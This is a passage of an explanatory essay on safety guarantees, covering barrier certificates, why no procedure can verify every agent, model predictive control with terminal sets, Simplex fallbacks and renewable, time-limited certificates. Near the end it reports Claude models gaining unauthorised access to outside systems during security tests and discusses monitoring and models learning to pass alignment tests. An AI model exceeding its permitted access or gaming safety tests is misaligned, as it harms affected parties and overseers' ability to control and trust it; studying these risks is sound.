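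Checking can be slow even for a fixed network. A network of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, computes a function made of linear pieces, and an exact check has to list the relevant ones. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports that listing these pieces took far longer than checking the conditions on them.

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) use the value functions that reinforcement learning already produces as certificates. An agent's value function estimates how much reward it can expect from each state. With a suitable reward, the value rises on average as the agent approaches its goal, so subtracting it from a constant gives a quantity that falls on average, as a certificate requires. The proof covers unlimited time and continuous systems. The experiments used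 a finite grid world, where they could solve for the values directly. In a larger system, the agent would have only an approximation of the values, which a verifier would still have to check.

The real case closest to the dosing example is *Vancomycert*, in which a neural network chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. The network has five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The invariant is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within the safe limit. One tool checks this for every permitted input to the network. A proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, then shows that the invariant keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses, provided that each dose has passed its peak before the next is given.

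This guarantee for a learned controller has no time limit, but it is limited in other ways. As written, the theorem adds up only the doses that the controller has given. Any drug already in the patient's blood affects the first dose but is then left out of the sum. Feeding the measured concentration to the network each time would probably close this gap, and the same invariant would still work. The model also assumes that the patient eliminates the drug at a constant rate, although too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys. Nobody has evaluated how well the network treats infections, and a network that prescribed almost nothing would also pass the safety proof.

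### Agents that no procedure can check

This programme has a limit that better solvers won't remove. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design for *corrigible* agents, which accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker changes the agent. A verifier might then face any program, and would have to decide whether the agent in its environment has any chance of ever misbehaving.

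Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever take a catastrophic action. For any computer program *P*, one can build an agent that runs *P* internally, does nothing else while *P* is running, and takes a catastrophic action if *P* halts. A procedure that could judge every agent could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

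Even a verifier who can read the code may only be able to wait for a violation, like the observer of an infinite trace. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It passed every bounded test up to a million steps.

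Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs that misbehave usually do so early, unlike the ones Tinley sabotaged at Siemens.

A finite horizon removes the impossibility, since the verifier can run the program to the end, but a correct answer can still take a long time to compute. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Any verifier that answers well before the horizon is wrong about that program, so a verifier that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the run itself.

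### Can sampling show that a probability is zero?

Nayebi's own solution is to check only the next *H* steps. An agent counts as safe if its probability of misbehaving within that horizon is exactly zero. Nayebi argues that a verifier can decide this efficiently by sampling, without learning private details such as the agent's weights. The verifier simulates the agent many times, adds noise to each result for privacy, and averages the noisy results to estimate the probability of misbehaviour. If the estimate is below 1/4, the verifier declares the agent safe.

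This test can't do what the definition requires. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of a thousand is unsafe by definition, but its estimated probability of misbehaving will be close to 0.001, so it will almost certainly pass. The error bound in the proof also only keeps the estimate within 1/2 of the true probability. By that bound, an agent is sure to fail only if it misbehaves in at least three quarters of runs, and even a perfectly safe agent isn't sure to pass. More samples would tighten the bound, but no number of samples fixed in advance can separate zero from every positive probability.

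A cleverer test is unlikely to help. An agent could pick random true/false values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is then zero exactly when no values make the formula true. A fast test for whether that probability is zero would therefore quickly solve every SAT problem (deciding whether a formula can be made true), and few computer scientists believe such a test exists.

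Akshay and colleagues face the same obstacle when they try to prove from samples that a system will eventually reach its target. In their example, the system waits in one state and has a small chance ε of moving on at each step. Until someone sees it move, it looks the same as a system that is permanently stuck. If ε is one in a million, seeing the move with 95% confidence takes about three million samples, and a smaller ε takes more.

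They fix this by assuming a known minimum probability, *p*_min, for every possible transition. With enough samples from each state, one can then learn which transitions exist. This wouldn't be enough for Nayebi's test, because it samples whole runs. If misbehaviour requires 30 coin flips to come up heads, each flip has a probability of 1/2, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a billion. The test would need a minimum probability for whole runs, which Nayebi doesn't provide.

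Sampling can still support a weaker but useful claim. After 300 independent runs without misbehaviour, one can be about 95% confident that the probability of misbehaviour per run is below 1%. This is a probabilistic bounded guarantee, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test.

### Systems built to be provable

The impossibility results concern arbitrary agents, which designers don't have to build, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They propose starting from components with proven properties, combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, and forcing every system to halt within a fixed number of steps. They add that this makes questions about alignment decidable but not easy, and that a decidable system may still be misaligned.

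Pérez-Acle's general reply is that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable class of programs that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, rather than a verdict on every program. The Linux kernel does this with small extension programs, admitting those that its verifier can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some that are safe. This approach can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried a very crude rule on small finite models, admitting only those that didn't contain the forbidden action at all. The rule admitted 72% of the safe models with three states, but only 47% of those with five.

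Nayebi thinks it unlikely that people will restrict the class of agents they build. That seems right so far for the agents themselves, since large neural networks are useful largely because nobody had to write them in a provable form. Checking each output of such a network isn't enough either. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model that stops after each answer can become an agent with no guarantee of halting once a program calls it in a loop, and a judge that assesses one answer at a time doesn't cover the loop.

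The restriction can instead apply to the agent's access. For example, a gate can enforce the earlier rule by blocking any dose that would take the load past 120 mg. Even if the agent were searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and planned to order a gram of the drug if it found one, the proof that the load stays within the limit would still be two lines long. But the gate must have the right load and clearance rate, and there must be no other route to the patient. An attacker who can rewrite the agent may be able to rewrite the gate too.

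## Controllers and planners that look only a short way ahead

A proof by induction covers every future step, but a machine that has to choose its next action within milliseconds usually works out only what could happen over the next few steps and picks the best course it finds. In the early 1970s, chess programmers described how this can go wrong.

### The horizon effect in chess

A chess program searches through sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies to a fixed depth. It then scores each final position with an *evaluation function*, which in the simplest case counts the pieces each side has left. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) described the *horizon effect*, unpredictable errors caused by how this scoring interacts with the rule for ending the search.

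Suppose a chess program cannot save its queen. It looks six half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and finds that it will lose the queen on the sixth. It can delay this by sacrificing a rook in a way that the opponent has to deal with first. The sacrifice and the reply take up two half-moves, so the program now loses the queen on the eighth, outside the search. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five, so the program compares a loss of nine with an apparent loss of five and gives up the rook. It still loses the queen later, for a total loss of 14. The total can grow, because when the loss of the queen comes back within six half-moves, the program may sacrifice something else to delay it again.

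ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* describes a classic example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which Black's pawns are bound to capture a white bishop. Any human player can see this at once. Early programs looked only about three half-moves ahead, so a forcing move and its reply used up most of the search.

The standard remedy is *quiescence search*, in which the program stops only at quiet positions. If captures are still possible at the maximum depth, it keeps searching, looking only at captures and perhaps checks, until none remain. Suppose the ordinary search ends just after White's queen has taken a protected knight. White appears to be a knight ahead, but searching one more half-move shows that Black can take the queen.

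This helps only with threats that count as noisy. If a piece is trapped but nobody can take it for another three moves, the position looks quiet and the program still gives the piece its full value. In 1992, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the program's delaying moves an unresolved defect, in a passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki.

### Planning, acting and planning again

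Many robots, vehicles and industrial plants use a similar method, *model predictive control*. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan the next *N* actions. It carries out only the first of them, measures where the system has ended up, and makes a new plan. With states *s*, actions *a* and harmful states *B* as before, and a cost *c* for each step, it solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} c(s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t = f(s_{t-1},a_t), \quad s_t \notin B$$

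Here *f* is the model, which gives the next state. Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that replanning lets the controller respond to new measurements, and that the constraints make the method suitable for safety-critical work. The horizon is short because the controller has to finish each plan before the next action is due, and Derajić's robots replan ten times a second.

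Each plan is guaranteed to avoid harm for *N* steps if the model is right and the controller follows the plan. But the controller takes only the first action and then needs another safe plan, which may not exist.

### A car that brakes too late

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 98 m away and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its controller plans three seconds ahead in one-second steps. It scores faster plans higher, so it delays braking whenever it can start by coasting and still avoid hitting the wall within those three seconds.

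At 98 m the car can coast for the full three seconds and still have 38 m left, so it coasts. The same is true at 78 m, though with less to spare. At 58 m, three seconds of coasting would end in the wall, but one second of coasting followed by gentle braking would not. The car coasts again, and now 38 m remain. Three seconds of full braking would cover

$$20 \times 3 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 3^2 = 37.5 \text{ m}$$

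The controller therefore still finds a plan that avoids the wall, with half a metre to spare. At the end of that plan, however, the car would still be moving at 5 m/s. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, but the car has only 38 m. After one second of full braking, it is 20.5 m from the wall and moving at 15 m/s. Another three seconds of full braking would carry it 22.5 m, so no safe plan exists. If the car keeps braking, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, roughly a tenth of a second after the end of the plan made at 38 m.

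The crash became unavoidable during the last second of coasting, when the distance fell below 40 m. The controller had a valid plan before and after that point.

The course notes *Recursive feasibility* give a similar example in code. A moving object's position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. It starts at position −1 with speed 1, and the controller plans three steps ahead. If the controller can change the speed by up to 0.3 per step, it always finds a plan. If it can change the speed by only 0.25, it finds a plan at the first step and none at the second. Even with the hardest possible braking from the start, the object would have passed the position limit on the fourth step, one step after the first plan ended.

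### Terminal sets

The usual remedy is to restrict where a plan may end. A *terminal set* is a set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe afterwards, and every plan has to finish inside it. For the car, a suitable set contains the states in which it can still stop:

$$\text{distance} \ge \frac{\text{speed}^2}{2 \times 5}$$

With this requirement, the car still coasts at 98 m and at 78 m. At 58 m, another second of coasting would leave it 38 m from the wall at 20 m/s, too close to stop. No plan that begins this way can end in the terminal set, so the car has to start braking at 58 m. Slowing by about 0.45 m/s during the first second is enough if it then brakes fully.

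The controller still looks only three seconds ahead. One second would work too, because the terminal set already accounts for the risk of the car hitting the wall later.

It would be easier to require every plan to end with the car at rest, but Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) warn in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* that this can drastically reduce the range of states in which a controller works. Our car takes four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a controller that plans three seconds ahead would have no valid plan at that speed, even on an empty road.

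A larger terminal set leaves the controller more freedom. The course notes compute the largest one by starting with all allowed states, discarding those from which every action leads outside the set, and repeating until no more states drop out. In their example with the 0.25 limit, the allowed positions and speeds form a square of area 4, which shrinks to about 2.59 after four rounds. So from about 35% of the allowed states, the controller is bound to break the limits later.

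The terminal condition can apply at the first planned step instead of at the end of the plan. If the allowed states already form a set that the controller can always stay in, it only has to enforce them at that first step, as Do Nascimento, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Constraint Horizon in Model Predictive Control*. The car would then have to be able to stop after its next action, and the rest of the plan would serve only to improve the drive.

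### Why a safe plan always exists

A controller is *recursively feasible* if having a safe plan now ensures that it will have one at every later step. Its terminal set *F* is much like an inductive invariant if no state in *F* is harmful and every state in *F* has a permitted action that leads to a state in *F*. The difference is that the controller has to choose the right action to stay in *F*.

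Recursive feasibility then follows by induction. Suppose the controller has a safe plan a₁, …, a_N, which takes the system through the states s₁, …, s_N and ends in *F*. It carries out a₁ and arrives at s₁. For its next plan, it could use

$$a_2,\; a_3,\; \dots,\; a_N,\; a'$$

where a′ is an action that keeps the system in *F*. The old plan has already established that s₂, …, s_N are safe, and the new final state is in *F* by the choice of a′. So the controller has a safe plan at this step as well, and the same argument applies at the next step and every one after that. The controller doesn't have to use this particular plan. It is free to pick a better one that also ends in *F*.

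For the car, a′ is one more second of full braking, or of standing still if it has already stopped. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a version in which the controller carries out several actions before it replans.

The proof assumes that the controller starts with a safe plan, that the model predicts the next state correctly, and that the solver finds a safe plan whenever one exists. Even when these assumptions hold, the argument fails if the constraints change. Derajić points out that when obstacles move or new ones come into view, the terminal set changes from one step to the next, so the end of the old plan may lie outside the new set. For example, if a lorry pulls out 30 m in front of our car, the earlier plan to stop before the wall no longer guarantees safety.

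### How long a horizon would be enough

Engineers can also do without a terminal set and plan further ahead. In *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove that this works for a broad class of linear systems. For any closed region strictly inside the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits forever, some finite horizon ensures recursive feasibility. But the horizon may have to grow rapidly as the region approaches the edge of that set, where the dangerous decisions are.

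For the car at 20 m/s, even a four-second plan is too short, although the car can stop in that time. At 58 m from the wall, the controller could plan to coast for one second and brake for three, which would leave the car half a metre from the wall at the end of the plan. It would therefore coast, and one second later it would have no safe plan. A five-second plan is long enough because it covers one second for the action being chosen and four to stop. At 30 m/s, the controller would need a seven-second plan. With the terminal set, a three-second plan works at any speed.

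We can calculate the horizon needed in this example by hand. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the required length is generally unknown and may be too long to compute with in real time.

### Measured results

*Reachability analysis* is a general way to compute terminal sets. For each state, it calculates how far the system can stay from danger if it always takes the best action. The terminal set consists of the states from which the system can avoid harm. The usual method stores a value for every point on a grid, which limits it to about five or six state variables. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate these values.

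*Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Jordana and colleagues, 2025) used a grid for a simulated car with four state variables. Derajić used a neural network for a real delivery robot, as did Wang and colleagues (2026) for a robot arm with 14 state variables. The table gives the share of successful runs at the shortest and longest horizons they tried.

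| System | Horizon | No terminal set | Terminal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 0.1 s | 80% | 100% |
| Simulated car | 0.4 s | 98% | 99% |
| Delivery robot | 0.5 s | 0% | 80% |
| Delivery robot | 3 s | 70% | 90% |
| Simulated arm | 0.24 s | 53% | 80% |
| Simulated arm | 0.6 s | 84% | 88% |

The terminal set made the most difference at short horizons. The delivery robot drove at a constant speed, so it could avoid obstacles only by steering. In Derajić's model, it moves at 0.5 m/s and has a minimum turning radius of 2 m. A half-second plan covers just 25 cm, and when an obstacle is that close, it is usually too late to turn. The percentages for this robot come from only ten obstacle layouts.

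Derajić's network takes about 2 milliseconds to produce a terminal set for the robot's surroundings, compared with about a second for the numerical calculation. On maps held back from training, the network classed 1.6% of all states as safe although the numerical solution classed them as unsafe. Derajić therefore makes no formal claim of recursive feasibility and relies on the test results.

The arm results support terminal sets less clearly. In simulation, using a longer horizon instead of a terminal set was about as safe and took about half the computing time. With ten steps and no terminal set, the controller avoided the obstacle in 81% of runs and took 16 milliseconds per plan. With six steps and a terminal set, it avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs but took 34 milliseconds, because the solver had to evaluate the neural network repeatedly. On the real arm, 80% of runs were safe with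 the terminal set and 30% without it, but there were only ten runs of each and the obstacle existed only in software.

Most of the arm's remaining failures came from the solver. In 72 of the 83 unsafe simulated runs with the terminal set, the solver first failed to satisfy the terminal condition while the network still classed the arm's state as safe. If the network was right, a safe plan existed but the solver didn't find it, a case the induction proof doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues add that a wider safety margin can make things worse, because a stricter condition is harder for the solver to meet.

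### Terminal sets that are only nearly right

An approximate terminal set can fail even if it contains no dangerous states. From some state in the set, the only safe route may lead outside it for a few steps before returning. This violates the second condition in the proof, and the controller may then have no valid plan.

Lunardi and colleagues designed a controller that tolerates such detours. If the planned state *r* steps ahead is in the set, at the next step the controller requires the state *r* − 1 steps ahead to be in it, and so on. Meanwhile, it tries to get the end of the plan back into the set, and each success restarts the countdown. If the countdown runs out, a fallback procedure ends the task and brings the system to rest.

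They tested this on a simulated arm with three joints, whose target was close to the limit of one joint. A controller without a terminal set broke a limit in 31 of 100 runs. Adding the terminal set as a penalty in the score, so that the solver could violate it and get a worse score, left the number of failures at 31. The countdown controller failed in five runs, or in three with a wider safety margin.

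In *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the countdown with a search that runs on many processors. Each processor makes a plan that must enter the safe set at a different step, and the controller uses the plan that is in the set at the latest step. A wider safety margin helped this arm, unlike the one with 14 state variables. Over 500 runs at each setting, failures fell from 13.4% with a 2% margin to 1.8% with a 15% margin, mostly because the emergency stop worked more often.

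The low failure rates in both sets of results depend on the assumption that the controller can calculate the emergency stop within a single 5-millisecond step. Neither group has reached that speed. In the 2023 tests, the calculation took the countdown controller up to 80 milliseconds, and Fontanari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is also too slow.

### Planners that gain from later harm

The car's short horizon was dangerous only because its controller also scored speed highly. If the controller had made the same three-second plans but rewarded distance from the wall, the car would have braked early and never hit anything. The controller would still not have looked far enough ahead to predict the later crash, but nothing would have pushed the car towards it.

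In other problems, the short horizon itself creates the incentive to cause harm. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 million litres of water on 1 June. The operator earns €25 for each million litres released through the turbines. No rain will fall before August, and from 1 July the nearby town will need 2 million litres of drinking water a day for 30 days. If the reservoir can't supply it, tankers will, at €5,000 per million litres.

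A planner that maximises income up to 30 June releases all the water and earns €2,500. The tankers in July then cost €300,000. A perfect forecast for July wouldn't change the plan, because nothing that happens in July affects the score. In a problem like this, a stronger planner does more damage, because any water left on 30 June counts as missed income and a stronger planner leaves less of it.

Extending the plan to 30 July would save the town's water, but the planner would still release the other 40 million litres, so the reservoir would be empty a month later. Replanning every day doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose electricity prices peak on 10 June. A 30-day plan made that morning runs to the end of 9 July, so it keeps 18 million litres for the first nine days of July and releases the other 82 million at once, before any later plan can cover the rest of the month.

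One solution is a terminal set: every plan for June has to end with at least 60 million litres in the reservoir. The modellers who stopped their power-system planner from emptying its storage used a rule of this kind. Another is a *terminal value*, a credit for whatever remains at the end. If the planner releases *r* million litres, its score in euros becomes

$$25\,r + V(100 - r)$$

where *V* gives the value of the water left over. A fixed price per litre won't work here. If the credit is above €25 per million litres, the planner releases nothing, and if it is below €25, the planner releases everything. The credit has to depend on how much is left. With €5,000 for each of the first 60 million litres and nothing for the rest, the best plan releases exactly 40 million litres and earns €1,000.

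If *V* were the best score achievable from each stock of water onwards, even a one-day plan would choose as well as a plan for the whole future. But finding that *V* means solving the long problem, so planners usually use an estimate. A chess program's evaluation function is the same kind of estimate, and it gave the doomed queen its full nine points.

Terminal sets and terminal values also fail differently. If the price of electricity rose enough that a million litres earned more than €5,000, a planner with the terminal value would sell the town's drinking water, while one with the terminal set would not. As Derajić notes, a terminal cost can only penalise a bad final state and can't exclude it. But if the reservoir held only 50 million litres on 1 June, no plan could end with 60 million. The planner with the terminal set would then have no valid plan, and the one with the terminal value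 would keep all the water.

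## Time-limited guarantees that are renewed

A car that replans every second has a guarantee for only the next few seconds, but with a terminal set it can keep driving safely, because each plan ensures that there will be another safe plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for whole AI systems. Under their proposal, the operator deploys a system for a limited period, and the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again by the end. The verifier then has to examine only what the system does in, say, the next month, which is far easier than examining everything it will ever do.

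### The renewal argument

Lasting safety follows if four premises are true:

1. Each certificate is correct: no harm occurs during the *H* steps it covers.
2. The verifier gives its verdict on the next period before the current certificate runs out.
3. If the verdict is no, there is a fallback that is safe from whatever state the system is then in.
4. Harm stops when the system stops.

The proof is by induction over certificates. Suppose the system holds a valid certificate and has caused no harm so far. It causes no harm while it waits for the next verdict, because the verdict arrives before the certificate expires. If the verdict is yes, the system again holds a valid certificate and has caused no harm, so the same argument applies to the next period. If the verdict is no, the fallback brings the system safely to a stop, and no harm follows. So a system that starts with a valid certificate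 never causes harm, however many times the verifier renews the certificate.

Renewal makes correct certificates easier to produce, since next month's world model can use this month's measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to disable the system if such signs appear. But an unnoticed mistake passes from one certificate to the next. And if each certificate leaves a small chance of harm, that chance recurs with every renewal.

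### How fast the verifier has to be

Suppose a check takes *V* days and the certificate covers *H* days, counted from the state in which the check began. By the time the certificate arrives, only *H* − *V* days are left. A verifier that starts the next check at once will finish it on day 2*V*, so it avoids a gap only if

$$2V \le H$$

Several verifiers working on overlapping periods can keep up as long as *V* is below *H*, but this costs more. Shortening the period reduces the computation but not the fixed work. If every check includes ten days of human review, a single team can't keep up with periods shorter than 20 days.

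Robots have the same problem on a smaller scale, so Derajić trains neural networks in advance to replace the slow safety calculation. Some of these networks learn only a non-negative correction, which the robot subtracts from its measured distance to the obstacle. However wrong the network is, the states it classes as safe never overlap an obstacle the robot has detected, but they may include states from which a crash is unavoidable.

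### Systems with no safe stop

The order to switch off the Boeing 787's power every 120 days worked because operators could do it on the ground. In flight, the fallback is to land, so a certificate with one hour left is of little use to an aircraft three hours from a runway.

Aviation rules already require a twin-engine airliner to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it on one engine within an approved time, which is three hours on some routes. The rule restricts the route while both engines are still working, because after a failure it is too late to move closer to an airport. Similarly, a renewable certificate must require that the fallback stay reachable throughout the period the certificate covers, which is a form of recursive feasibility.

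Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving isn't safe. They propose a trustworthy backup that brings the car to a safe state, possibly with further backups behind it. The main system has to satisfy a full specification of safety and functionality in the situations it was designed for. The backup has to satisfy only a smaller core of safety requirements, but its world model assumes less about the surroundings. The verifier is most likely to refuse a certificate when something unusual has happened, so a backup that relies on ordinary conditions could fail at the same time as the main system.

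### Simplex

The *Simplex* design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has a fallback ready at every step. It combines an untrusted controller, which performs well but can't be verified, with a simple trusted one. Engineers first work out the recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe. Whenever the untrusted controller proposes an action, a switch calculates which states could come next. If all of them are recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.

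For the car from the last section, the trusted controller can be full braking at 5 m/s². The recoverable states are then the car's terminal set, the states from which it can still stop before the wall. Suppose a neural network is driving the car at 20 m/s and commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for one second. The car would travel 21 m and reach 22 m/s, and would then need 48.4 m to stop. If the wall is 70 m away when the command is given, 49 m would remain, so the switch allows the action. If the wall is 69 m away, only 48 m would remain, so the switch blocks the action and the car brakes.

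Each certificate in this renewal scheme lasts one step. The check is fast because engineers worked out the recoverable states in advance, and whenever it fails, the fallback still works. Engineers must verify the trusted controller, the switch and the set of recoverable states, but not the network. The trusted controller can keep the system running. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight computers ran sophisticated new control software with simpler control laws from the older 747 as a backup.

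An untrusted controller can still weaken the fallback in ways the model leaves out. If the network's driving overheats the brakes so that they can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40 m. The switch would keep approving actions from which the car can no longer recover.

Recoverable states are harder to identify for an AI agent that writes software or sends email. The nearest equivalent is probably the distinction between actions that people can undo and actions that they can't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a safety case for the company's Claude models, similarly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes monitoring that reviews an action later from measures that can block it. Later review works as a fallback only if someone can still reverse the action.

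### Hardware that expires

A system might also keep running after its certificate has lapsed. Dalrymple and colleagues list time-limited, or "mortal", AI hardware among the useful things engineers could build without a complicated specification. A kill switch, which they also list, works only if someone decides to use it and the signal arrives, whereas time-limited hardware stops the system unless someone extends its time. Such a chip could require a new cryptographic permit every month. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe secure hardware that erases its private keys when someone tampers with it.

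Such a chip would enforce the expiry date, but whoever holds the key could renew the permit without checking anything. A copy of the model on ordinary chips would keep running. A chip that stops while the car is moving is dangerous, so the car would need its backup controller on separate hardware with a later expiry date.

### Effects that continue after shutdown

In the original dosing example, it is enough to end treatment before the load passes 120 mg. Suppose instead that each 10 mg dose reaches the blood five days after the patient swallows it. A doctor measures the blood every day and ends treatment once it holds more than 110 mg. That happens on day 21, at 112 mg. But four doses are still on their way, and the load peaks at 128 mg on day 25. To keep the load from passing 120 mg, the doctor would have to refuse the dose on day 18, when the blood holds only 97 mg.

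Harm that appears long after its cause creates the same difficulty on a larger scale, and so does anything an AI system leaves behind, such as a scheduled task or altered code. Tinley's programs at Siemens, for example, could fail without further work from him.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026. Ending the test run did not undo the intrusion, and Anthropic could not tell the affected party about it until it discovered the intrusion in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

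The assumption that harm stops when the system stops is therefore often false, but a stricter certificate would not need it. It would have to cover the effects of everything the system does in the next month, whenever those effects appear, including the effects of switching it off. This fits the requirement in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition that the world model include all relevant future effects. It also means that renewal reduces the verifier's work less, because the verifier has fewer actions to examine but may still have to predict their consequences years ahead.

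### Dated risk reports

AI companies have begun to publish safety assessments that resemble renewable certificates, though the evidence behind them is much weaker than a proof. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 posed a very low but not quite negligible risk. They assessed the risk from *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend, and in particular from misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models within a stated scope. An assessment limited in this way expires when a new model falls outside the scope, whatever the date.

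Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that the report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It bases this on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. If such misalignment existed anyway, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

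METR's researchers agreed with the rating but relied mainly on the first claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

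### Why a claim about limited capability expires

A claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe can be good evidence of safety, but only until someone builds a stronger model. Suppose a dangerous task needs eight times the capability of today's best model, and that capability doubles every four months. The claim then holds for three doublings, or a year. If the tests might understate the model's capability by a factor of four, the claim is reliable for only four months.

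A model changes much less once its training is finished, although better tools and instructions can still improve its performance. A claim about one named model can therefore stay valid longer than a claim about whatever model a company is currently using. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the 15 July cutoff, so the August report doesn't cover it.

Safeguards can also become less effective as models improve, but developers can strengthen them. They can't strengthen the argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited while they are working to increase those capabilities. To renew the certificate for a stronger model, they eventually need a different argument, and METR found the alternatives in Anthropic's report unconvincing.

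It is also becoming harder to tell when the claim has expired. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. A saturated test shows that a model has at least a certain ability, but an argument from limited capability needs an upper limit. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", and a sudden jump would make any expiry date based on steady growth too late.

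Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. One difficulty is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

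### Late verdicts and missing fallbacks

METR published its misalignment review on 20 October, 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report describes. At that speed, a single reviewer could avoid gaps only if each certificate covered at least 194 days. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took 113 days. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. If so, the outside warning came almost four months late.

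Reviewers rely partly on evidence that doesn't exist yet when a certificate begins. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found the evidence inadequate. The section relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate any key field, as did the absence of public reports of it doing so. This is reasonable evidence about the months that had passed, but nobody could have used it to approve the model at the start.

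A later report can also show that an earlier certificate was wrong. According to ai.rud.is, the August report retroactively worsened one of the ratings for chemical and biological weapons because Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against misuse. The gap lasted longer than the interval between the two reports.

It isn't clear what would happen if a reviewer refused to renew a guarantee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin objected that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Companies can still choose to slow down, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and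 Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of misalignment incidents. But the renewal argument depends on a fallback that takes over whenever the reviewer refuses, even when stopping would be expensive. For a newly released model, the obvious fallback is to return to the previous model, provided that the previous model's certificate is still valid and nothing the new model did needs undoing.

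## Small risks per action that add up

Each renewal of a certificate carries a small risk. A gate that approves single actions repeats such a risk much more often, because an AI agent may take thousands of actions a day and the gate usually allows some risk in each.

### From one action to many

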